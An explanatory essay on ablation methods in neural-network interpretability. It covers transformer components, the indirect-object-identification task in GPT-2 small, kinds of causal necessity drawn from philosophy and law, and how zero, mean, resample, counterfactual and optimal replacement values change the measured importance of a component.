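# What partial and stochastic ablation can and cannot show about causal importance in neural networks

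## Components, ablation and the effect being measured

In neural network research, ablation means running a trained network with one of its parts removed or replaced and comparing the output with that of the intact network. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. If a behaviour disappears when a part is removed, it presumably depended on that part. Neuroscientists reason similarly when they study a brain region by looking at what fails when the region is damaged.

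Researchers can test the importance of a part of a neural network by removing it completely, weakening it by degrees, switching it off at random together with other parts, or leaving it in place and using a gradient to estimate what removing it would do. These methods can give different answers about the same part of the same network. Understanding why requires knowing what the parts are and what exactly an ablation experiment measures.

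### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Training sets its weights. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for each input. Most ablation experiments change the activations and leave the weights as they are.

For each token position the network carries along one long vector, the residual stream. The stream starts as an embedding, a vector that encodes the token and its place in the text. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so that the stream is a running sum of everything the layers have produced so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared it to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and layers affect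 one another only through it. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the stream after layer $l$ is

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $a^{l}$ is the output of an attention layer and $m^{l}$ the output of an MLP layer.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from their streams, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word's position much of the weight.

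An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons.

After the last layer the network rescales the stream, a step called layer normalisation, and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

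$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Only differences between logits matter here, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Adding 2 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by about 7.4.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) use "component" to mean anything that adds its output to the residual stream. Comparing methods is easier with a slightly broader definition, in which a component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately, including a piece of a weight matrix.

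### The usual test case

Much of the evidence about ablation comes from testing one small model, GPT-2 small, on one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made the task well known. The standard prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

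Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also gave substantial probability to words other than the two names.

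They then traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, a subset of components proposed as its mechanism. The circuit includes three "name mover" heads in the late layers, which attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output. Four "S-inhibition" heads a little earlier reduce the attention the name movers give to the repeated name (S stands for the subject, here John). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) calls IOI the canonical interpretability benchmark for GPT-2 small, and researchers still try new methods on it first, partly because they can check them against so much earlier work.

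### Four choices in every ablation experiment

The effect of an ablation is the difference between a measure of the network's output with the component ablated and the same measure for the intact network. To measure it, a researcher has to make four choices.

A claim about causal importance has to specify the component, including its size. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well at IOI when they knocked out any single MLP layer other than the first. When they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first together, it could no longer do the task. Whether the MLP layers matter for IOI therefore depends on whether the component is one layer or all eleven.

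The experimenter must also choose what replaces the component's output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for that output, so the replacement must be an actual value, whether zero, an average or a value from another input.

The measured effect depends on the choice of prompts, even within a task as narrow as IOI. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that, on 300 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 in which the object changing hands was "the keys", but only 19 of the other 255. An ablation effect averaged over all 300 would mix prompts on which the behaviour exists with those on which it mostly doesn't. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn more generally that results from copying activations from one run into another hold only for the distribution of prompts used.

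Last comes the output measure. Four are common:

- the probability of the right token;
- the logit difference, meaning the right token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong one;
- the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability;
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$, which compares the intact network's whole distribution $p$ with the ablated network's distribution $q$.

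Changing only the measure of an ablation's effect can reverse which of two components appears more important. Suppose a network can continue the standard prompt with only three words, "Mary", "the" and "John", whose logits are 3.5, 3.4 and 0. Component P raises the logits of both names, so removing it lowers each by 2. Component Q lowers the logit of the repeated name, "John", so removing it raises that logit by 2.

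| | Probability of "Mary" | Logit difference, Mary − John | Loss | KL divergence from intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 52% | 3.5 | 0.66 | 0 |
| P removed | 13% | 3.5 | 2.04 | 0.45 |
| Q removed | 47% | 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

P is important and Q hardly matters if the effect is measured by probability, loss or KL divergence. If it is measured by logit difference, P has no effect and Q accounts for more than half of the network's preference for the right name. A cruder score, based only on whether "Mary" beats "John", would not change if either one were ablated.

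All of these numbers are correct. P helps the network produce a name at all, Q helps it produce the right one, and the measures differ in which of these effects they pick up. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) discuss a head like P that boosts every name. They argue that it should not count as part of the IOI mechanism, which is one of their reasons for preferring the logit difference.

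Zhang and Nanda also ran into the problem in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that make the right name less likely, one of them head 11.10 (the layer number, then the head number). Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in each sentence to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, then restored the heads' original activations one at a time and measured how far each moved the output. With the altered sentence, the original answer, "Mary", had an average probability of only 0.03, so a head that lowers it further has almost no room to show its effect. Restoring 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the cut-off for detection. The same head stood out clearly when they measured logit difference, which can fall below zero.

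Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components add to the residual stream, so their contributions roughly add up in logits. Probabilities are less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so they advise looking at the two logits separately and computing several measures, which takes almost no extra effort.

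### Total and direct effect

Changing a component alters the residual stream that later layers receive, so their outputs may change too. Whether the experiment allows those changes is separate from the four choices above.

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when everything after the component recomputes as usual. This is what an ordinary ablation measures. The direct effect is the change when the researcher holds every other component at the value it had in the intact run, so that only the component's own contribution to the final sum differs. Writing $Y$ for the output measure, $c$ for the component's normal activation, $c'$ for its replacement and $M$ for all the other components, which have values $m$ in the intact run, McGrath and colleagues' definitions come to

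$$\text{total} = Y(c \to c') - Y, \qquad \text{direct} = Y(c \to c',\ M = m) - Y.$$

The running sum makes the direct effect easy to calculate. If the final rescaling factor is also held fixed, each logit is a sum of one term per component. A component's term is its output multiplied by the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Rushing and Nanda give an example with round numbers, in which a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Changes elsewhere in the network in response to the ablation must offset the other 0.3.

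A component can also have a large total effect and almost no direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found this when they ablated early layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which makes sense for layers that mainly prepare information for later ones. A component at an earlier token position cannot affect the prediction directly, because its output reaches the final position only through an attention head. For example, a head that operates at the second "John" in the IOI prompt has a direct effect of exactly zero, even if it is indispensable to the task.

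Researchers partly choose what counts as a "direct" effect. Wang and colleagues found the name movers with path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. Their direct route to the logits excluded other attention heads but let the MLP layers respond, so their definition is looser than McGrath and colleagues'. They found the S-inhibition heads only when they traced a different route, through the name movers.

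### Four measures and two toy networks

Four ways of measuring a component's importance recur throughout the literature:

- Partial scaling multiplies the component's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1 and records how the output changes.
- Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with the one it had on another input drawn from the data.
- Stochastic masking draws a mask at random, that is, a list of factors saying how much of each component to keep, and measures the effect over many draws.
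- Gradient attribution removes nothing and estimates the component's effect from the slope of the output with respect to its activation.

The phrase "partial ablation" has two meanings in the literature. In parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split weight matrices into simple pieces, it means keeping a fraction of a piece. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) use it this way. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), an ablation is partial if the replacement value can still depend on the current input, and total if it can't.

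The two meanings only partly overlap. Halving a head's output is partial in both senses, because half of an input-dependent vector still depends on the input. Replacing the head's output on the Mary-and-John sentence with its output on the same sentence with other names is partial only in Li and Janson's sense, because none of the original activation remains but the replacement still depends on the sentence's grammar. From here on, "partial scaling" refers to the first meaning.

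In a real transformer nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it helps to try the measures on networks small enough to work out by hand. Two will do. Each has two components, with activations $a$ and $b$, and one output $y$:

- the either-suffices network, $y = \min(1,\ a + b)$, in which $a$ or $b$ alone gives the full output;
- the both-needed network, $y = \max(0,\ a + b - 1)$, in which the output needs both.

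Both networks are easy to build from the standard nonlinear unit $\max(0, x)$, since $\min(1, s) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - s)$. On inputs that show the behaviour, $a = b = 1$ and both networks output 1. On inputs that do not, which are equally common, $a = b = 0$ and both output 0. Watching them run on ordinary inputs therefore cannot tell them apart.

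## What it means to say that a component is necessary

Ablation separates the two toy networks at once. Take an input that shows the behaviour, so that $a = b = 1$, and let zero be the replacement value. The outputs are then:

| Removed | Either-suffices, $\min(1,\ a+b)$ | Both-needed, $\max(0,\ a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 0 |

In the both-needed network, "$a$ is necessary for the output" is clearly true. The claim is harder to judge in the either-suffices network, because removing $a$ alone changes nothing, but once $b$ is removed, the output stays at 1 only because of $a$.

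### Three kinds of necessity

Researchers who call a component necessary can mean three different things. To distinguish them, let $Y(S)$ be the output measure after an experimenter removes every component in the set $S$ and lets the rest of the network recompute. $Y(\varnothing)$ is the measure for the intact network. The behaviour fails if removing $S$ lowers the measure by more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, so that $Y(\varnothing) - Y(S) > \varepsilon$.

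- A component $c$ has single necessity if the behaviour fails when $c$ alone goes: $Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{c\}) > \varepsilon$.
- A set $S$ has joint necessity if the behaviour fails when the whole set goes at once: $Y(\varnothing) - Y(S) > \varepsilon$.
- A component $c$ has contextual necessity if the behaviour survives the loss of some set $T$ of other components, but fails when $c$ goes too: $Y(\varnothing) - Y(T) \le \varepsilon < Y(\varnothing) - Y(T \cup \{c\})$.

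For simplicity, the last definition covers only removing the other components. An experimenter could also weaken them or overwrite them with other values, and any resulting state would count as a context.

In the both-needed network, $a$ and $b$ each have single necessity. In the either-suffices network, neither has single necessity, but the pair has joint necessity. Each also has contextual necessity there, because the output stays at 1 when only the other is removed and falls to 0 when both are. The effects of removing each component alone do not add up to the effect of removing both. Removing both lowers the output by 1 in either network, but the separate effects sum to 0 in the either-suffices network and to 2 in the both-needed network.

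Single necessity is contextual necessity with nothing else removed. Minimal sets connect contextual necessity to joint necessity. A set is minimal if removing all of it breaks the behaviour and removing any smaller part of it does not. Every member of a minimal set is contextually necessary, because the behaviour survives when the other members are removed and breaks when that member is removed too.

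Removing more components doesn't always do more damage. In the network $y = 1 + a - b$, with both activations at 1, removing $a$ takes the output from 1 to 0, and removing $b$ as well brings it back to 1. So $a$ is singly necessary, although the pair is not jointly necessary. Braun and colleagues' parameter decomposition method counts both components in such a pair as causally important if they can be removed together but not separately.

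Contextual necessity is easy to establish, because the removal has to matter in only one state of the other components. Ruling it out is very hard. For a single head among the 144 in GPT-2 small, an experimenter would have to try every subset of the other 143 heads, about $10^{43}$ subsets, and partial scaling would add more cases.

### Replacement value, inputs and tolerance

Under each of these definitions, whether a component counts as necessary depends on the replacement value, the set of inputs and the tolerance that the experimenter chooses.

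Suppose we replace a component with its average activation, which is 0.5 in the toy networks because their two kinds of input are equally common. Replacing both $a$ and $b$ with 0.5 in the either-suffices network gives $\min(1,\ 0.5 + 0.5) = 1$, so the two components are no longer jointly necessary under this replacement.

Whether a component is necessary also depends on the inputs. So far, $a$ and $b$ have always had the same value. On inputs where $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, $a$ has single necessity even in the either-suffices network, since nothing else supports the output. The claim must also specify whether the behaviour has to fail on every input or only on average. In the both-needed network, removing $a$ lowers the output by 1 on inputs that show the behaviour and has no effect on the rest, so its average effect over all inputs is 0.5.

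The tolerance alone can make components appear redundant. Suppose ten components each contribute 0.1 to an output of 1, without interacting, and the tolerance is 0.15. No component has single necessity, because removing one lowers the output by only 0.1, but any two have joint necessity, because removing both lowers it by 0.2. These verdicts look like those for the either-suffices network, although no component here could support the output alone.

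A checkable claim would therefore be, for example, that replacing $a$ with zero lowers $y$ by more than 0.5 on inputs where $a = b = 1$.

### The but-for test and its failures

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about cases like the either-suffices network, in which an effect has several causes, each sufficient without the others. They call this overdetermination. The usual test for a cause is the but-for test, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, developed the best-known philosophical theory based on this idea. Lewis imagined a world as similar as possible to ours in which a small local "miracle" deletes A and the laws of nature then run as usual. An ablation comes close to this, because the experimenter overwrites one activation, contrary to what the network would have computed, and the rest of the computation then runs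 with the weights unchanged.

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that questions about what would have happened instead often have no definite answer. If a driver had not been going ten miles over the speed limit, they might have been driving a little slower, or they might have been playing golf. In an ablation, the question has a definite answer only because the researcher chooses the replacement value.

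Wright and Puppe's main objection to the but-for test is that it gives the wrong answer under overdetermination. For example, two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and destroy it. The house would still have burned without either one, so by the but-for test neither fire caused the loss. A few courts accept this result, but many find some way to count both fires as causes. Lewis set such cases aside as "useless as test cases" because he thought people have no firm opinions about them. Wright and Puppe reply that nearly everyone firmly regards both fires as causes.

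An obvious fix is to imagine removing both fires together, which tests for joint necessity. But then anything added to the pair also counts as part of the cause, since removing the two fires and a parked car would also have saved the house. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, blocks this by requiring causes to be minimal. Without that requirement, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing. Large ablations have the same problem. When Wang and colleagues removed eleven MLP layers from GPT-2 small, the IOI behaviour broke, but the result didn't show which of the eleven had contributed.

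### Causes as parts of sufficient sets

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) starts from sufficiency instead. In its example, experts blame a house fire on a short-circuit. The short-circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned stove could also have started a fire. Nor was it sufficient, because a fire also needs something flammable nearby. It was an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that was itself unnecessary but sufficient (an INUS condition). $A$ is an INUS condition of $P$ if, for some $X$ and $Y$, $P$ happens exactly when ($A$ and $X$) or $Y$ holds, and neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient alone.

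The toy networks are limiting cases of this formula. The both-needed network has an $X$ but no $Y$, and the either-suffices network has a $Y$ but no $X$. Mackie calls the components in either network "at least" INUS conditions. A real attention head always has an $X$, because it affects the output only together with other parts of the network. But Mackie thought that people who say $A$ caused $P$ usually also imply that no other sufficient condition was present. In the either-suffices network, $b$ is present whenever $a$ is, so this implication is false and $a$ doesn't qualify as the cause.

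The NESS test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held, even if the effect would have happened without it. Wright (1985) developed the test in *Causation in Tort Law* from an idea in H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*. When two fires reach a house and either alone would have destroyed it, both are causes, because each fire, together with the house, the oxygen and the fuel in between, forms a set that is sufficient but would not be without that fire. The but-for test gives the same answers as NESS when only one sufficient set is present.

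Contextual necessity is roughly the NESS test applied to networks. A component $c$ is contextually necessary if the behaviour survives when we remove $T$, which is everything outside some sufficient set, but fails when we remove $c$ as well.

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2001) proposes a definition that fits even more closely, because it describes a situation with equations, as one would describe a network. Halpern illustrates it with a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If either is enough to start the fire, the fire variable equals the maximum of the lightning and match variables. If both are needed, it equals the minimum. When activations are 0 or 1, these equations are exactly the either-suffices and both-needed networks.

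Under the original definition, $a = 1$ is a cause of the output if changing $a$ would change the output in some contingency, which the experimenter may create by setting other variables to values they did not have. (Roughly, the output must also still occur in that contingency when $a$ keeps its actual value.) In the either-suffices network, $a$ is a cause because the experimenter can set $b$ to 0, and contextual necessity gives the same result. Halpern's modified definition is stricter because it allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. The cause in the either-suffices network is then the pair, and $a$ is only part of it. In the both-needed network, $a$ and $b$ are separate causes under every version.

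Halpern also handles preemption, in which one cause prevents another from taking effect, by holding variables at their actual values. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break. A direct-effect measurement holds the other components fixed in the same way, so a backup component cannot switch on and mask the effect of the removal.

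Under the more permissive versions, some odd things count as causes. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If there is also a third candidate, for whom nobody votes, the original definition makes the two people who voted for B causes of A's victory, because if the other votes had been split differently, one of them switching to the third candidate could have produced a tie. Similarly, if a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, this counts as a cause of the drinker's survival, because the antidote would have mattered had there been poison. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, responded to such cases by adding a theory of what is normal, and a later refinement excludes contingencies less normal than what actually happened.

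Contextual necessity has the same weakness. If a component matters only after an experimenter has disabled fifty others, its importance in that state may not be relevant to how the network normally works.

### Causes that single removals miss

Interpretability researchers mostly rely on the but-for test, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that they therefore miss the same causes the test does. In one example, a neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms both feed a third that predicts country names. The third neuron saturates, so once either input is active, the other adds little. If every prompt tested activates both detectors, removing either one alone barely changes the output, and a researcher who tests components one at a time may discard both.

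Mueller suggests using more varied prompts, some of which would activate only one detector. Mueller also suggests injecting a high activation where a component is inactive, as well as removing the component where it is active, and keeping it if either intervention has an effect. In the toy networks, when $a = b = 0$, setting $a$ to 1 changes the either-suffices output from 0 to 1 but leaves the both-needed output at 0. Injection therefore detects the dependence that removal misses in the either-suffices network, but misses the one that removal detects in the both-needed network.

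Even together, the two tests don't find every component that has contextual necessity. Suppose three components produce the output whenever at least two of them are active. Removing one when all three are active changes nothing, and neither does injecting one when none is active. Both tests therefore miss all three components, although each has contextual necessity. Mueller accepts that some search over sets of components may be unavoidable and suggests a greedy search as a compromise, since nobody can test every combination.

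How much this matters depends on how often real networks resemble the either-suffices network. Trained networks contain a good deal of redundancy, but as of 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstration that components in a large language model simultaneously overdetermine an effect. When an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable share. But circuit searches typically keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, and in the network with ten equal contributors, a threshold can discard all ten. Mueller also argues that missing even a few components is not an acceptable loss, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the omissions could systematically hide those kinds.

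Mueller treats backup heads, which become active when an experimenter removes another head, as preempted causes, and says that single ablations will find the main head and miss the backup. This is true unless the backup fully compensates for the removal. In that case, ablating the main head doesn't change the output, so the main head fails the but-for test, just as Suzy's throw does.

Dependence also need not carry through a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the boulder is not why the hiker is alive. Mueller found a related gap in a circuit for continuing numbered lists that earlier researchers had traced in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it, because the search had kept only components with enough effect on the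 final output. Mueller ran the search again with the feature's activation as the output measure and found detectors for particular numbers in the earliest layer, then detectors for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. These components help to explain how the network produces the feature, though the first search missed them.

### Sufficient circuits, and how many there are

A set of components $S$ is sufficient if the behaviour survives the removal of everything else or, in the notation above, if the components outside $S$ have no joint necessity. Sufficiency doesn't determine whether the behaviour survives the removal of $S$ itself. In the either-suffices network, for example, $a$ is sufficient but has no single necessity. Showing that a small circuit reproduces a behaviour when it runs alone therefore doesn't show that the intact network depends on that circuit. A component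 can also have single necessity without being sufficient, as $a$ does in the both-needed network.

Braun and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires every set that includes the causally important components to suffice. In the either-suffices network, $a$ alone passes this test because the output stays at 1 for any value of $b$ between 0 and 1, but $b$ alone passes it equally well.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the sufficient circuits in a tiny network they had trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They enumerated every possible circuit in it and ran each one with all other neurons and connections removed. Of these circuits, 85 made no errors. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with their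 activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that might implement their steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding steps of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, that could not be extended to cover more activation values.

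As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which suggests that networks with more to do have less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 valid circuits there.

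The count of 85 probably overstates how many meaningfully different perfect circuits there are. The researchers did not require circuits to be minimal, so two of the 85 may differ only by a connection that does nothing. Counted the same way, the either-suffices network has three perfect circuits: $a$, $b$, and the two together. Because every circuit ran alone, these counts measure sufficiency, but the circuits can also show that a component is necessary. If a component appears in every perfect circuit, then the network without it is not a perfect circuit, so the component has single necessity. One could therefore find the neurons that the XOR network cannot do without by looking for those common to all 85.

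### The function and the training run

A function may be necessary even when no particular component is. The either-suffices network can lose either $a$ or $b$, but something has to contribute 1 to the sum. Mackie quotes the philosopher Michael Scriven, who used the phrase "ghost of necessity" for cases where one of a group of possible factors has to be present but any of them will do. For the IOI task, GPT-2 small might need some way of steering attention away from the repeated name even if it doesn't need these four S-inhibition heads.

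Testing whether a behaviour requires a function means ablating all the components that can perform that function together. The behaviour may survive because the experimenter overlooked one of these components, or fail because the removed components also did other necessary work. Mueller notes that all earlier information passes through the whole residual stream at the end of a layer. Overwriting the stream there would remove the function's output, whichever earlier components computed it, but would also remove everything else in the stream. It can also be unclear which functions a behaviour requires. For example, one can compute XOR as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for it within the depth they allowed.

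A component can also be called necessary in the sense that a network trained without it would not have learned the behaviour. No ablation at run time can test this, because ablation keeps the weights that the network learned with the component present. In the both-needed network, removing $a$ takes the output to 0. But $a$ and $b$ always agree on ordinary inputs, so a network that never had $a$ could have learned $y = b$ and given the same outputs. Conversely, a component that makes no difference in the finished network may have helped training to find the solution. Testing this kind of necessity requires training several new networks with the component and several without it, all from the start, and comparing what they learn.

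## What to put in a removed component's place

Whether a component looks necessary can depend on the replacement value. In the both-needed network, on an input that shows the behaviour, setting $a$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Setting $a$ to its average of 0.5 lowers the output to 0.5, and setting it to its value on another input chosen at random leaves the output unchanged half the time.

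### Five replacements

Let $c(x)$ be a component's normal activation on input $x$. Let $f(x, r)$ be the network's output on $x$ when an experimenter sets that activation to $r$ and everything after it recomputes. Most published experiments use one of five values for $r$:

| Ablation | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | $r = 0$ |
| Mean | $r = \mathbb{E}[c(X')]$, the average over a dataset |
| Resample | $r = c(X')$, where $X'$ is a random input from the dataset |
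| Counterfactual | $r = c(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an altered version of $x$ |
| Optimal | $r = r^*$, the constant that disturbs the output least on average |

Zero ablation is the simplest, but nothing in ordinary training makes zero mean "no signal".

Mean ablation keeps the part of a component's output that is the same across inputs and removes only the part that varies, so the result depends on which inputs go into the average. Suppose a head signals that a name comes next. Its average output over IOI prompts still carries that signal, because a name comes next in all of them. The signal would mostly disappear from an average over ordinary text.

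Resample ablation also preserves what all the inputs have in common, and it uses a value the component really takes. The effect measured from a single draw is noisy, so researchers average over many draws.

In counterfactual ablation, the experimenter deliberately chooses the input that supplies the replacement. For an IOI prompt, this is usually the same sentence with different names, so the replacement differs from the original only in what the task is about. The method works best when the two sentences line up token by token. Li and Janson give an example of two that don't, "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it, so "city" in the first sentence would receive the activation computed at "a" in the second. Of the five methods, only counterfactual ablation is partial in Li and Janson's sense.

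### The either-suffices network under each replacement

Suppose we replace both components of the either-suffices network, $y = \min(1,\ a+b)$, and measure the squared difference between the new output and the normal one.

| Replacement for $a$ and $b$ | Output where it is normally 1 | Output where it is normally 0 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean (0.5 each) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
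| Resampled from two separate inputs | 0 a quarter of the time, otherwise 1 | the same | 0.5 |
| Resampled from one input | 0 half the time, otherwise 1 | the same | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual (an input of the opposite kind) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal (for example 0.25 each) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Mean ablation preserves the behaviour where it normally occurs and switches it on everywhere else, so the output no longer depends on the input.

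The two kinds of resampling give different results because $a$ and $b$ normally agree. If we draw their replacement values separately, the behaviour disappears only when both come from inputs without it, which has probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. If we draw both values from a single input, they still agree, so the behaviour disappears half the time.

None of this is visible in the average error, which is 0.5 for zero ablation, mean ablation and both kinds of resampling. Counterfactual ablation has an average error of 1 because the output still depends on the input but is now always wrong.

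### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the output. Deletion removes information that the activation carried about this particular input, so later layers no longer receive it. Spoofing adds false information. The replacement may make the network treat the input as a different one. It may also conflict with what the other components carry, which can produce a combination the network was not trained to handle.

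Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, whose output depends entirely on one component. Normally it gives the right label a probability of 1. Without the component's information, a sensible output would give each label a probability of 0.5, which is a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from the normal output. If the classifier instead received the component's activation from the other input, it would give the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence would be infinite.

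To measure how much a network relies on a component's information, we would ideally delete that information without putting misleading information in its place (spoofing). Training with dropout is one way to do this. It sets random activations to zero, so the network learns to treat zero as missing information. But Li and Janson point out that retraining produces a different network from the one under study, and that dropout encourages redundancy, which makes behaviours harder to locate.

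### The best constant

Their own solution is optimal ablation. Write $f(x)$ for the intact network's output and $\mathcal{L}$ for a measure of how far two outputs differ, which in their experiments is mostly the KL divergence. If the replacement is always $r$, the average damage is

$$g(r) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(f(X, r),\ f(X))\big],$$

and the optimal constant $r^*$ is the value that makes $g(r)$ smallest. Li and Janson call the average damage from an ablation its loss gap, so the optimal gap is $\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(r^*)$.

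No replacement that ignores the input can have a smaller gap, and the proof is short. Any such method draws a value $R$ without regard to $X$. (For zero and mean ablation, $R$ is always the same number or vector.) Because $R$ and $X$ are independent, the average damage among the runs in which $R$ equals some value $r$ is just $g(r)$. The method's gap is therefore an average of $g$ over its draws, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum:

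$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_R[g(R)] \ \ge\ g(r^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because the replacement activation depends on the input. In the extreme case where $\pi(x) = x$, the replacement is the original activation and the gap is zero.

$r^*$ usually cannot be computed exactly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The mean is the best constant if the loss is squared error and the later computation is linear in the activation, with coefficients unrelated to the activation. Real networks and the toy networks are both far from linear, which is why the mean does so badly in the table above.

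Li and Janson compared the methods on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, ablating them one at a time on IOI prompts:

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

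For the median component, a better choice of constant therefore removes about nine-tenths of the zero-ablation gap and two-thirds of the mean-ablation gap. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier measure of deletion where a good counterfactual exists, so they count the high rank correlation in favour of their method.

Optimal and counterfactual ablation agree more closely on the ranking of components than on the size of their effects. For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the average optimal gap is about 12% of the average counterfactual gap. Some of the components with the largest counterfactual gaps must therefore have far smaller optimal gaps, and those are the components that researchers most want to understand.

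### Is the excess all spoofing?

Li and Janson conclude that when any other total ablation does more harm than optimal ablation, the excess is "entirely" due to spoofing. They argue that the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do, yet it does less harm. The extra harm therefore cannot come from lost information.

The excess damage is spoofing only if spoofing covers every kind of harm other than deletion. Suppose a component outputs 1 on every input, and a later layer needs this 1. Zero ablation breaks the network, while the optimal constant is 1 and has no effect. The damage from zero ablation is not deletion, because the component never carried any information about the input. But it would be odd to describe the damage as false information about the input, since the network has only lost a constant it needs.

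The best constant can also hide a dependence. Suppose we ablate only $a$ in each toy network and again average the squared error over both kinds of input:

| Replacement for $a$ alone | Either-suffices | Both-needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Resample | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Optimal | 0 | 0 |

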